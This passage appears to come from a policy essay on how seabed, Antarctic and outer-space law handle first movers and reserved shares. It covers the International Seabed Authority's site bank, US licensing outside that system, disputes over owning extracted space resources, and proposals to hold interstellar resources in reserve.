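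The exit rules also assume that industry grows slowly. A state that wants to leave the Madrid Protocol has to wait at least five years after a conference has voted, which gives other states plenty of time to respond to a planned oil rig. But an industry that doubled every year would become 32 times as large in five years. If it doubled every month, it could grow from humanity's present power use to a full Dyson swarm within that time.

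## The deep seabed, where half of each site was set aside

The Antarctic Treaty leaves open who owns Antarctica, but the law of the deep seabed bars anyone from owning the ocean floor beyond national limits. An international body decides who may mine there. A company that wants a site usually has to find two and hand one over for countries that cannot mine yet. A supporter of the long reflection might like a similar rule for space, because it would let first movers begin without taking everything. The seabed rule has been in force since 1994, but nobody has mined commercially under it, and the United States is now preparing to license mining outside it.

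### From a speech to a treaty

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to reserve the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction for peaceful purposes and to use its resources "in the interests of mankind". Some delegations were suspicious. In the United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo quotes a member of the US House of Representatives who thought the United States, as a paying member, was entitled to know why Malta had raised the matter.

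Pardo worried that coastal states would divide the whole ocean floor among themselves. A 1958 convention gave each of them the seabed out to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far as anyone could exploit it. Better machines would therefore extend these states' rights, perhaps until their claims met in the middle of the ocean. The prize was polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that grow over millions of years and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo cited an estimate that the nodules in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years, compared with 40 years' worth on land. He thought an international agency could be earning $5 billion a year for poor countries by 1975.

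In 1969 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling on everyone to leave the resources of the deep seabed alone until states had agreed on a system for them. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and most of the countries that might have been able to mine voted against.

A year later, on 17 December 1970, the Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, meaning that it belongs to no state and its resources are for everyone's benefit. This time no state voted against, though 14 abstained. Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Ceylon, who chaired the seabed committee, called the draft "the highest degree of agreement attainable" in a letter quoted by a speaker at the United Nations (1970). States found it easier to agree on the principle than on who would mine, how much they could take and who would get the money. A conference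 worked on those questions and the rest of the law of the sea from 1973 to 1982.

Part XI of the resulting Convention on the Law of the Sea covers the international seabed, which it calls the Area. No state may claim any of it, and all rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the same principle to the Moon. The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, acts on mankind's behalf. Every member has a seat in its Assembly, and a Council of 36 approves contracts with advice from a Legal and Technical Commission of independent experts. The convention also provided for the Enterprise, a company to mine for the Authority. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts. Holders may survey the seabed and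 test equipment, but not mine commercially.

### How an applicant divides a site

A policy brief by the International Seabed Authority (2024) explains how the reserved-area system works for nodules:

1. An applicant from a developed country proposes an area of up to 150,000 km², in one or more pieces, that is large and rich enough for two mining operations.
2. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its survey data for both.
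3. The Legal and Technical Commission checks the data and recommends which part the applicant should get.
4. The Council licenses that part to the applicant and puts the other in a "site bank".
5. The Enterprise or a developing country can later apply to explore the part in the bank.

Suppose a company surveys 120,000 km² of seabed. The northern 50,000 km² has 14 kg of nodules per square metre and the southern 70,000 km² has 10 kg, with the same metals in both. Each part holds 700 million tonnes, so the company can draw its line between them. If it instead splits the site into northern and southern halves of equal area, the northern half holds 800 million tonnes and the southern half 600 million. The Authority can take the richer half, which leaves the company with 100 million tonnes less than a fair division would have.

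Children share a cake in the same way when one cuts and the other chooses. If the cutter makes pieces of size *s* and 1 − *s*, she gets the smaller one. She therefore does best with *s* = ½, so nobody has to trust her to be fair.

But the Authority has to be able to tell which half is richer. If it picks the richer half with probability *p*, the company can expect 800 − 200*p* million tonnes from the uneven division, which is less than the 700 million from an even one whenever *p* is above 0.5. A company that made the rich half look poor, and so lowered *p* to 0.2, could expect 760 million. Applicants therefore have to hand over their data, but the data can be sparse. The early reserved areas had 2,785 sampling stations, or about one for every 370 km². Samples were 10 to 15 km apart in some places and up to 100 km apart in others.

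The system also gives latecomers free prospecting, since someone else has already surveyed the areas in the bank. In 2013 UK Seabed Resources received 57,720 km² in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico, and gave up 58,280 km². Two years later a Singaporean company got a contract for all 58,280 km².

For two other kinds of deposit, metal sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the Council decided it was too hard to find two equal sites. It lets applicants offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead, though that venture may never exist. Every applicant for sulphides has chosen that option, and Russia is the only applicant to have set aside an area of crusts, covering just 3,000 km².

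### What the early investors kept and what the 1994 agreement dropped

Several countries and companies had spent heavily on exploration before the convention existed, and might have ignored a treaty that took away their head start. The conference therefore let them register as pioneer investors if they had spent at least $30 million. A pioneer got exclusive rights to explore a site before the convention took effect, but had to contribute a second site to the bank. Seven registered: India, Japan, France, the Soviet Union, China, South Korea and Interoceanmetal, a mostly eastern European group that includes Cuba. Together they contributed just over a million square kilometres, and each eventually kept 75,000.

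In 1980, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act to license American companies until a treaty was ready. President Reagan then refused to sign the treaty because of Part XI, and most other industrialised countries also held off ratifying it.

To win them over, governments negotiated an agreement in 1994 that changed Part XI. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) prints in italics the provisions that no longer apply. Companies no longer have to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise, and the Authority can no longer cap production to protect countries that mine the same metals on land. Member states don't have to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, so the Enterprise has to start with joint ventures. The agreement also removed a rule that would have let a large majority of members change the mining system later and bind the rest.

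Reserved areas survived, with concessions to the companies that contribute them. A contributor gets the first chance to join the Enterprise in a joint venture in the area it contributed. If the Enterprise hasn't applied for the area within 15 years, the contributor can apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years don't start until the Enterprise is operating independently of the Authority's secretariat, which had not happened when the Authority published its 2024 brief.

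Most industrialised countries then joined. The United States signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, and the Clinton administration asked the Senate to approve both texts (US Senate, 1994), but the full Senate never voted on them. The United States still hasn't joined, although Part XI's supporters gave up much of what they wanted partly to bring it in.

### Who has used the reserved areas

By 2024, seven contractors sponsored by developing countries had taken 502,411 km² of the bank of reserved areas, about 36% of the total area contributed for nodules, while the Enterprise had taken none.

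| Sponsoring state | Area taken (km²) | Who contributed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiribati | 74,990 | South Korea |
| Jamaica | 74,916 | Interoceanmetal, South Korea, a UK company |
| Nauru | 74,830 | Germany, Russia, Interoceanmetal |
| Tonga | 74,713 | Germany, Japan, South Korea, France |
| China | 72,745 | Russia, Interoceanmetal, China |
| Cook Islands | 71,937 | a Belgian company |
| Singapore | 58,280 | a UK company |

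Subtraction leaves about 888,000 km² in the bank, although the Authority's brief gives 839,218 km² in one place and 963,119 km² in another.

These figures make the system look more successful than it is. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, and China has both contributed to the bank and taken from it. Nauru and Tonga sponsor Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), which are both subsidiaries of a Canadian company, The Metals Company. GSR, a Belgian company, gave up the Cook Islands' area and holds the licence next to it. Greenpeace (2020) objected that GSR's parent and two other companies were using subsidiaries to reach reserved areas through island states, and that the terms were secret, so nobody could tell what the islands gained for the risks they took. GSR answered that the Authority's contractors are subject to a confidentiality condition.

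An island state like Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, takes on real risk as a sponsor because it has to make sure its contractor obeys the rules. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advised that poor sponsors have the same duties as rich ones. It wanted to stop companies from seeking out lenient sponsors.

The bank reserved areas for developing countries but didn't give them ships, engineers or money. A small country without these can use its reserved area only by finding a partner that has them, and the partner can ask for most of the profit. A reserve of distant galaxies would have the same weakness if the people it was meant for had no source of energy for launching probes.

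### Nauru's deadline and the calls for a pause

The 1994 agreement also contains a rule meant to stop members from blocking mining by never finishing the regulations. If a state says that one of its contractors intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to complete the regulations. If they are still unfinished after that, the Council must consider and "provisionally approve" any application it receives. Lawyers disagree about whether this lets the Council reject an application.

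Nauru invoked the two-year rule on behalf of NORI in June 2021, which gave the Council until 9 July 2023 to adopt mining regulations. The Council missed that deadline, and its members said nobody should mine commercially until the regulations were ready. They aimed to adopt the regulations in 2025 but missed that date too.

Deadlock keeps miners out of Antarctica, whereas the two-year rule was meant to make delay on the seabed work in their favour. In practice, the rule mostly created pressure. NORI did not apply when the deadline passed, and the Council never had to decide whether it could refuse an application.

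Meanwhile, a growing number of governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, were asking for a moratorium until scientists understand what mining would do to deep-sea life, which is slow to recover and poorly known. In July 2026 Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, argued for agreeing on rules now. According to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), she said that without them people risked repeating on the seabed the injustice and destruction they had caused on land. Greenpeace and the Center for Biological Diversity, quoted in the same report, argue that adopting rules is an irreversible step because it would open the way for the Authority to approve mines.

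Both sides want to prevent a free-for-all. The campaigners have the stronger argument if the lack of rules is holding companies back, and Carvalho does if companies will mine anyway. The Assembly closed a few days later without its 172 members agreeing on a mining code, and dpa-AFX reported that more than 45 states now supported a moratorium.

### The American route around the Authority

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. Within days, The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues licences under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980.

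The US government argues that mining in international waters is a freedom of the high seas, much like fishing, and that it may license its own citizens to mine there. The United States never joined the convention, and a treaty doesn't normally bind countries that haven't joined it. Opponents reply that the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds all countries. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) says only that American licensing "arguably" violates customary law, and no court has decided the question.

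The government's other argument is about China. Samoa News' *Cook Islands Seabed Authority maintains exploration of deep-sea minerals continues* cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals it tracks, with an average share of about 70%. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, told other countries' energy ministers that the nodules were full of metals the United States needed and only had to be vacuumed up. But China's advantage is largely in refining, and mining nodules doesn't add refining capacity. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), which favours the project, says the company is still looking for processing plants overseas or hoping to develop new ones in the United States.

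On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. TMC USA did so the next day, and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 km². In May NOAA certified the company's separate application to explore another 122,000 km² (Investing News Network, *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License*, 2026). Certification only allows an environmental review to begin, despite the article's headline. Two conservation groups sued in September, complaining that NOAA had not published the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

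The two applications cover 187,000 km², about two and a half times what one of the Authority's nodule contractors usually holds. The 1980 act doesn't require the company to set any of that area aside for others. The area TMC USA wants to mine overlaps with the contract areas of NORI and TOML, which came entirely from the site bank. If NOAA grants the permit, an American company could mine seabed that other countries gave up for the developing world.

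As of November 2026 NOAA had issued no permit. A decision is due by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), but it again concerns certification, and an environmental review would still follow. The Metals Company had said in the spring that it expected the whole process to end by March 2027. At least three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the same zone. The US government is also leasing seabed in its own waters, where one company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

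The Authority can't stop NOAA, but it has contracts with NORI and TOML. Its Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to find out whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the commission singled out these two. The companies took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, in the chamber's first contentious case, and said nobody had told them what they had done wrong. On 18 July 2026 the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give the companies enough information to respond. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) stresses that these orders are provisional and don't settle the dispute.

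Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract by five years, as PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports. (Nauru had just changed its name to Naoero.) Gerard Barron, who runs The Metals Company, said in the company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) that its two subsidiaries had spent hundreds of millions of dollars "on the promise of a fair regulatory framework". His complaint about procedure seems reasonable, since the judges found it at least plausible, but it is harder to sympathise with a company that wants the framework's protection while it prepares to mine outside it.

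A company may have a practical reason to want both an American licence and a contract with the Authority. The 1980 act disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed, and a licence under it is exclusive only against other Americans and citizens of countries with matching laws, so it would give no legal protection against a Chinese ship. A contract with the Authority keeps out contractors from all the Authority's member states, including China.

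### Why the reserve lasted until 2025

For decades, nobody lost much by respecting the reserve. The nodules in the early reserved areas lie 4,300 to 5,300 metres down. Western companies tested ways of collecting nodules in the 1970s, then mostly gave up as metal prices fell. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and none led to a mine. The United States could have bypassed the Authority at any time since 1994. Its restraint until 2025 mainly shows that it had little reason to act sooner.

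Suppose the metal in a reserved site is worth 100 and costs 150 to extract. A company that leaves it alone gives up nothing. If the metal's value rises to 400, the company gives up a profit of 250 by leaving it alone, although the law hasn't changed. It is still unclear whether mining nodules would be profitable. But a government that fears depending on China might support a mine that loses money, so there can be pressure to mine the reserve before mining is profitable.

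Nauru is a member of the Authority and applied pressure through its rules, so the other members could slow it down. They have no vote on what the United States does. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the seabed system went ahead without the United States, the world's largest economy.

Members still have some influence over an outsider. The convention bars them from recognising mineral rights acquired outside the system and makes them responsible for their own companies. The Metals Company is based in Canada, which is a member, and may need refineries, investors and customers in other member states. If enough of those governments refused to cooperate, mining under an American permit could be difficult or unprofitable. A self-sustaining industry in space would be much less exposed to such pressure, because it could use what it extracted to build more of itself without selling anything to Earth.

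## Outer space law and the right to take what one finds

Unlike the deep seabed, space has no authority that a mining company is supposed to ask for permission. The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every major spacefaring country has joined. It bars governments from claiming places in space but does not mention mining, and governments still disagree about whether a miner would own what it dug up. For the long reflection, this gap may matter more than the ban on claims, because a company could take Mercury apart without claiming to own it.

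### Free to use, forbidden to own

The treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October, according to the UN's space office, UNOOSA. Nobody had yet walked on the Moon, and each superpower wanted to be sure the other could not claim it.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, in the FAA's copy, leaves all states free to explore and use space "on a basis of equality", with free access to every area of a celestial body. Article II bars national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. A base in space therefore creates no title, however long it stays, unlike a base under the rule of effective occupation. This removes one reason to hurry, much as Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty did.

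Because Article II mentions only "national" appropriation, a few people have argued that private citizens may claim land in space. The American Gregory Nemitz claimed to own the asteroid Eros, and after a NASA probe landed on it in 2001, he sent the agency a $20 parking bill. NASA refused to pay, and American courts dismissed his case. Most lawyers think private claims fail because a property title is worth little unless a government enforces it, and a government that enforced one in space would itself be appropriating the place.

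### Whether a miner owns what it extracts

Suppose a company digs 100 tonnes of ice out of an asteroid and sells it as rocket fuel, without claiming the asteroid itself. The dispute is over whether the company owns the ice.

The United States argues that the freedom of use in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty includes the freedom to remove resources, and that Article II does not restrict ownership of them after that. The United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of a Legal Subcommittee meeting in April 2026, records this argument. People who agree often compare space resources to fish, since a crew owns what it catches on the high seas even though no state owns the sea. *Resource extraction in outer space* suggests another parallel in the US General Mining Law of 1872, which let prospectors own the ore they dug from public land.

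Past practice also supports the American position. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kg of lunar samples, which other governments have treated as American property. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny Soviet samples of lunar soil for $442,500. The best argument is probably the practical one that the freedom to use space would be worth little if nobody could put lunar ice in a fuel tank and keep others from taking it.

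Russia disagrees, and told the subcommittee that space resources are an integral part of outer space, so the rules for outer space apply to them. On this view, digging up the ice does not free it from the ban on appropriation. Article II also rules out appropriation by "use", and a company that removes all the ice from a crater leaves nothing there for anyone else to use. The G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, objected to national laws that allow the exploitation of celestial bodies and wanted any new rules to protect equitable access.

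The comparison with fish has two weaknesses. Fish can replace themselves, unlike ore, and the law of the sea treats minerals differently from fish. Under Part XI, nobody may own nodules from the deep seabed except through the International Seabed Authority, so each side can cite the law of the sea as precedent.

The 1872 law is also a poor fit. A prospector could keep rivals off a claim while he worked it, because the government controlled the land. No government can grant that right on an asteroid, so under the American reading a company owns the ice it extracts but has no exclusive right to the rest of the deposit. American courts once applied a similar rule to oil, letting each landowner keep whatever oil his own well produced, even if it had drained from under a neighbour's land. Neighbours drilled too many wells and pumped as fast as they could, which wasted a lot of oil. Companies mining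 the same ice deposit would have the same reason to hurry.

The American case is strong for small amounts. Even Germany, which wants international rules, told the subcommittee that the treaty supports limited use of resources for a mission's own needs. Most of the disagreement is about scale, and the treaty does not specify how much a party can take before use becomes appropriation.

### The Moon Agreement and the national laws

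The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to settle rights to resources in space. It makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and requires its parties to set up an international regime for mining when mining is about to become feasible. The regime would have to share the benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon. The same rules cover the rest of the Solar System except Earth.

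The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984, after five states had ratified it. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left it with 17 parties, none of which had landed a spacecraft on the Moon. France and India signed it but never ratified it.

Countries that joined the Moon Agreement promised to create a mining regime before knowing its terms. The seabed negotiations, still under way in 1979, suggested that American companies might face an international competitor and be forced to sell technology. The L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts, lobbied against the agreement in Washington, and the Senate never voted on it. Developing countries also had little reason to join early, since they would gain little from a promise to share unless countries able to mine had made it too.

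Even the Moon Agreement may allow private ownership of extracted resources. It bars anyone from owning natural resources "in place", and Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) cites those words as evidence that the ban no longer applies once a miner has removed the resources. The organisation favours settling space, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the text supports it. Australia is a party to the agreement and also works with the United States on principles that permit extraction.

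Some governments have written their own interpretation of outer space law into national law. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own, transport, use and sell any space resources they obtain, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. In the same act, the United States denied that it was claiming any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law that let companies own space resources and was open to any company with its registered office there. The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2019 that provides for mining permits, and Japan passed one in 2021 that sets out how a licensed company becomes the owner of what it extracts.

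Japan gave its first licence to the company ispace, which had agreed to sell NASA lunar soil for $5,000. NASA had signed four such contracts in 2020, one of them for $1, largely to set a precedent for buying and selling on the Moon. ispace's first two landers crashed, in 2023 and 2025, before it could sell any soil.

None of these laws can bind another country. But later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Russia and the G77 therefore have a reason to keep objecting, even while nobody is mining.

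### The Artemis Accords and the UN talks

The United States has sought wider support for its reading through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that it and seven other countries signed in 2020. NASA counted 76 signatories in September 2026. China and Russia have not signed, and China is building up its own organisation for a lunar research station. The Accords are not binding and apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or armed forces, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) explains.

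Two of the Accords' provisions affect whoever arrives first. One affirms that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The other provides for safety zones around operations, where newcomers should notify and coordinate with whoever is already there. A zone should be no larger than the operation needs, end when the operation does and respect free access to the area. Safety zones have a reasonable purpose, because a lander's exhaust can throw dust and rock a long way. But the first to arrive also proposes the boundary, and an operation that never ends could keep its zone indefinitely. Russia told the UN subcommittee that such zones would create a special legal regime for the parts of a celestial body that someone had developed.

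UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* describes a United Nations working group's five-year plan to agree on principles by 2027 and possibly have the General Assembly adopt them. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, written in July 2025 by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separates the points with general support from the contested ones. The contested part contained almost exactly the Accords' sentence about extraction, along with temporary safety zones and a duty not to destroy a celestial body. Space Renaissance International noted that the group had provisionally added the extraction sentence to the text at a meeting in September 2025.

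In April 2026 Freeland told the subcommittee that a consolidated draft would be ready by early September and that the group still hoped for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations transcript of his report. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that members of the parent committee could not agree on their annual report in June, which left them without an agenda for 2027. They also could not agree on whether to use the term "developing countries". The committee now has 110 members and decides everything by consensus.

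Agreement on the principles would also have limited effect, because they would not be binding. Britain wants them to use "should" instead of "shall" to make that clear. The United States called it counterproductive to discuss sharing the benefits of resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale. In Antarctica, by contrast, governments preferred to negotiate before anyone made a big discovery.

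### How a wire could hold a mountain ridge

A country might be able to keep others away from a valuable place without claiming it or extracting anything. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) shows how this could happen on the Moon.

The Moon's axis is tilted by only about 1.5°, so at the poles the Sun stays close to the horizon all year. A few ridges and crater rims there, called peaks of eternal light, are in sunlight almost all the time. Solar panels on them would need few batteries, and some nearby craters, which never get sunlight, may contain ice. Together, the peaks cover only about one square kilometre. Near the south pole, the spots lit more than 70% of the time measure just a few hundred square metres each.

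Elvis and colleagues imagine a country that lays a bare wire 100 metres long on one of these ridges. The wire is a radio telescope for watching the Sun at wavelengths longer than 10 metres, which Earth's atmosphere blocks. The telescope would do real science, and there are scientific reasons for its site and length. The Sun hardly ever sets on the ridge, and a record without gaps is much easier to analyse. A telescope can tell directions apart to within roughly the wavelength divided by its length, here 10/100 of a radian or about 6°, so a shorter wire would do worse.

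Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens every installation on the Moon to visitors from other countries. But visitors have to give notice and avoid interfering with normal operations, and any rover near the wire would overwhelm the wire's signal with radio noise or risk knocking over its posts. So the duty not to interfere would keep visitors away from the wire. Other countries could request consultations under Article IX, which covers activities that might cause harmful interference, but the treaty has no procedure for deciding who is right if the consultations fail.

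The country would have the ridge to itself, and nobody else could use it to power a mine in the crater below. If a rival wanted the site badly enough, the country might trade its cooperation for concessions elsewhere on the Moon.

A safety zone around the wire could keep others out of a much larger area. If other machines had to stay one kilometre away, the zone would cover about 3.3 square kilometres, more than three times the area of all the peaks together. The peaks are scattered, so one zone could not contain them all, but the zones around a few well-placed wires might cover the best ones.

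Other countries would reply that Article II forbids appropriation by occupation, whatever the occupier calls it. Elvis and colleagues accept that this is open to argument. A court might also decide that the science was a pretext, as the International Court of Justice did in 2014 when it ordered Japan to stop a whaling programme it had described as research. But that case took nearly four years, and the court could hear it only because both parties had accepted its jurisdiction. Engineering might help more than law, since panels raised 10 metres off the ground would get sunlight more than 90% of the time across an area of 200 by 500 metres near the south pole.

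Elvis and colleagues prefer licences that expire, perhaps with compensation for countries that are shut out. They doubt that states could negotiate a new treaty, so they suggest informal standards, such as limiting an experiment to as much of a site as its science justifies. They also warn supporters of first-user rights that someone else may be the first user.

### First come, first served in orbit

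Orbits already work this way. A satellite 35,786 km above the equator circles Earth once a day, so it appears motionless in the sky and a fixed dish can point at it. This geostationary orbit is about 265,000 km around, but it has room for only about 180 satellites on the same frequencies, because they have to stay roughly two degrees apart or a dish will pick up two at once.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the register of positions and frequencies. A government files its plans for a satellite, and later filers must avoid interfering with it. Nobody owns a position, but an operator that keeps replacing its satellites can hold one for decades. Filing is also cheap. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people, filed for 16 positions that it hoped to rent out, and it kept six after other operators complained. To limit such claims,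 the ITU cancels a filing if no satellite is using it within seven years. Like effective occupation, the deadline makes an unused claim harder to keep but favors whoever can launch soonest.

In December 1976 a group of countries on the equator, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, rejected this system in the Bogotá Declaration and claimed sovereignty over the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of Earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the countries below and not part of outer space, which the treaty never defines. They also complained that a rule of first arrival gave the orbit to the few countries that could reach it.

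Their physical argument was weak, because the gravity of the whole Earth keeps a satellite in that orbit, just as it keeps the Moon in its own. Other governments did not accept the claim, but Colombia's constitution still lists its segment of the orbit. The Dutch Treaty Database records a Colombian declaration that nothing in the Outer Space Treaty contradicts the rights Colombia claims, and Germany's reply that the declaration has no legal effect because of Article II.

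Their complaint about fairness had more effect. In 1988 the ITU adopted a plan that reserves at least one orbital position, with certain frequencies, for every member country. Most commercial satellites use other frequencies, which are still assigned first come, first served.

Low orbits have no such reserve. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the American radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. Ziady, in *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*, puts the number of satellites now operating at about 16,700, so the new constellation, Starmind, could have up to about sixty times as many.

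SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). The intervals match those that the ITU set in 2019 to stop operators from reserving huge constellations on paper. The schedule is generous at first but then very demanding, as SpaceX would have to add about 365 satellites a day between the second and third deadlines.

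The FCC's approval covers only certain backup and control radio links, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must submit a final plan for limiting debris before it puts any satellites above 600 km. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse, partly because of the risk of collisions.

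Nobody allocates the physical room in low orbit. SpaceX plans to use orbits with near-constant sunlight, which are scarce for much the same reason as the peaks on the Moon. A rival would be free to enter them under Article I, but it would have to steer around whatever was already there. Blue Origin was still waiting for an answer to its own request for orbital data centres when SpaceX got its approval, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The FCC has no power over a Chinese constellation, so the order might encourage China to fill the same orbits first. SpaceX already carries most of the mass that reaches orbit, which gives it a large advantage in any race for them.

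### Asteroids, sunlight and other stars

If miners own what they remove, it is unclear whether they can come to own a whole celestial body by removing all of it. The treaty bars states from appropriating a celestial body but does not define one. In 2023 NASA hired TransAstra to build an inflatable bag that could enclose an object in space, and a large enough bag could capture an entire small asteroid. Few governments would object to that, but machines taking Mercury apart for a Dyson swarm would also remove all of it, one load at a time. On the American reading, each load could be lawful. Freeland and Ahmed's draft includes a clause against destroying celestial bodies, which would address this directly. Even Space Renaissance International supports the clause, though it opposes giving any international authority the power to approve mining.

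The law is even less clear about the Sun's energy. Russia counts energy and radiation as space resources, while bracketed words in the UN draft would exclude solar energy from the definition. If the exclusion survives, the principles might cover the metal in a solar collector but not the light it catches. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX's application called its data centres a "first step" towards a civilisation that uses all of its star's power. If each of the million satellites collected 100 kilowatts, they would together collect about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output. A swarm large enough to shade other people's collectors might count as harmful interference under Article IX, but that would only entitle those affected to ask for consultations.

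The Moon Agreement applies only within the Solar System. The Outer Space Treaty has no stated limit, so Article II presumably prevents governments from claiming planets around other stars, and Article I presumably leaves everyone free to use them. Some writers have proposed new clauses on travel beyond the Solar System. Without them, a company could argue that its probe may lawfully turn all the loose material around another star into factories, and that the company owns those factories. A government that wanted to claim the star itself could withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice, long before its probe arrived, because reaching even the nearest star would take more than four years at nearly the speed of light.

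## Proposals to hold the reachable universe in reserve

The Outer Space Treaty leaves everyone free to use the planets around other stars, so a company able to send a probe there would need little more than its own government's permission. People who want humanity to decide together have suggested several ways to keep those planets in reserve. Governments could ban interstellar launches until they agree on terms, or let settlers use only a fixed share of the available resources. Humanity could also finish the long reflection before settling space on a large scale.

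### A clause about other stars

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests adding a clause to any new space law, national or international. The clause would allow travel beyond the Solar System, and ownership claims there, only with international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes.

He thinks a person drafting a new law could include such a clause without much pushback. Governments presumably consider fast expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years, so they are hard to interest in the subject but also have little reason to object. 80,000 Hours adds that countries care less about distant gains than humanity as a whole should, so they might vote generously on such questions to look cooperative, though it admits that this may not hold in practice. The Moon Agreement is a discouraging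 precedent, because the spacefaring powers stayed out of it even though mining the Moon was still decades away.

The exception for science would need careful wording. Armstrong and Sandberg thought a 30-gram payload could start a settlement, and a scientific probe could easily carry one. A fairly simple test is whether the probe can slow down. A craft that flies past another star at a tenth of light speed can photograph its planets but can't build anything on them. Inspectors would still have to check that it wasn't carrying a second, smaller craft that could slow down.

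MacAskill would also consider rules that apply only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments could sign early without giving anything up until the trigger. But if the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1% to equal size in less than seven years, and if it doubled every month, in less than seven months. The Antarctic Treaty took effect eighteen months after it was signed. So a conditional rule has to be legally in force, with inspectors ready, well before its trigger.

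Money may also be the wrong thing to measure. A factory that uses everything it makes to build more factories has no sales, so it might hardly appear in economic statistics, but its power use would be much easier to detect.

### Intelsat and the problem of expiry dates

MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. A law might last 20 years, or until computers have done a certain amount of work, in case AI does centuries' worth of thinking in a few years. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

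MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent. The United States was far ahead in the technology and started with majority ownership. Other countries might have refused to accept this permanently, but the first agreements were only interim. Members began negotiating definitive agreements five years later, and these took effect four years after that. In a shorter essay, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill again credits the temporary terms with helping to bring in other countries.

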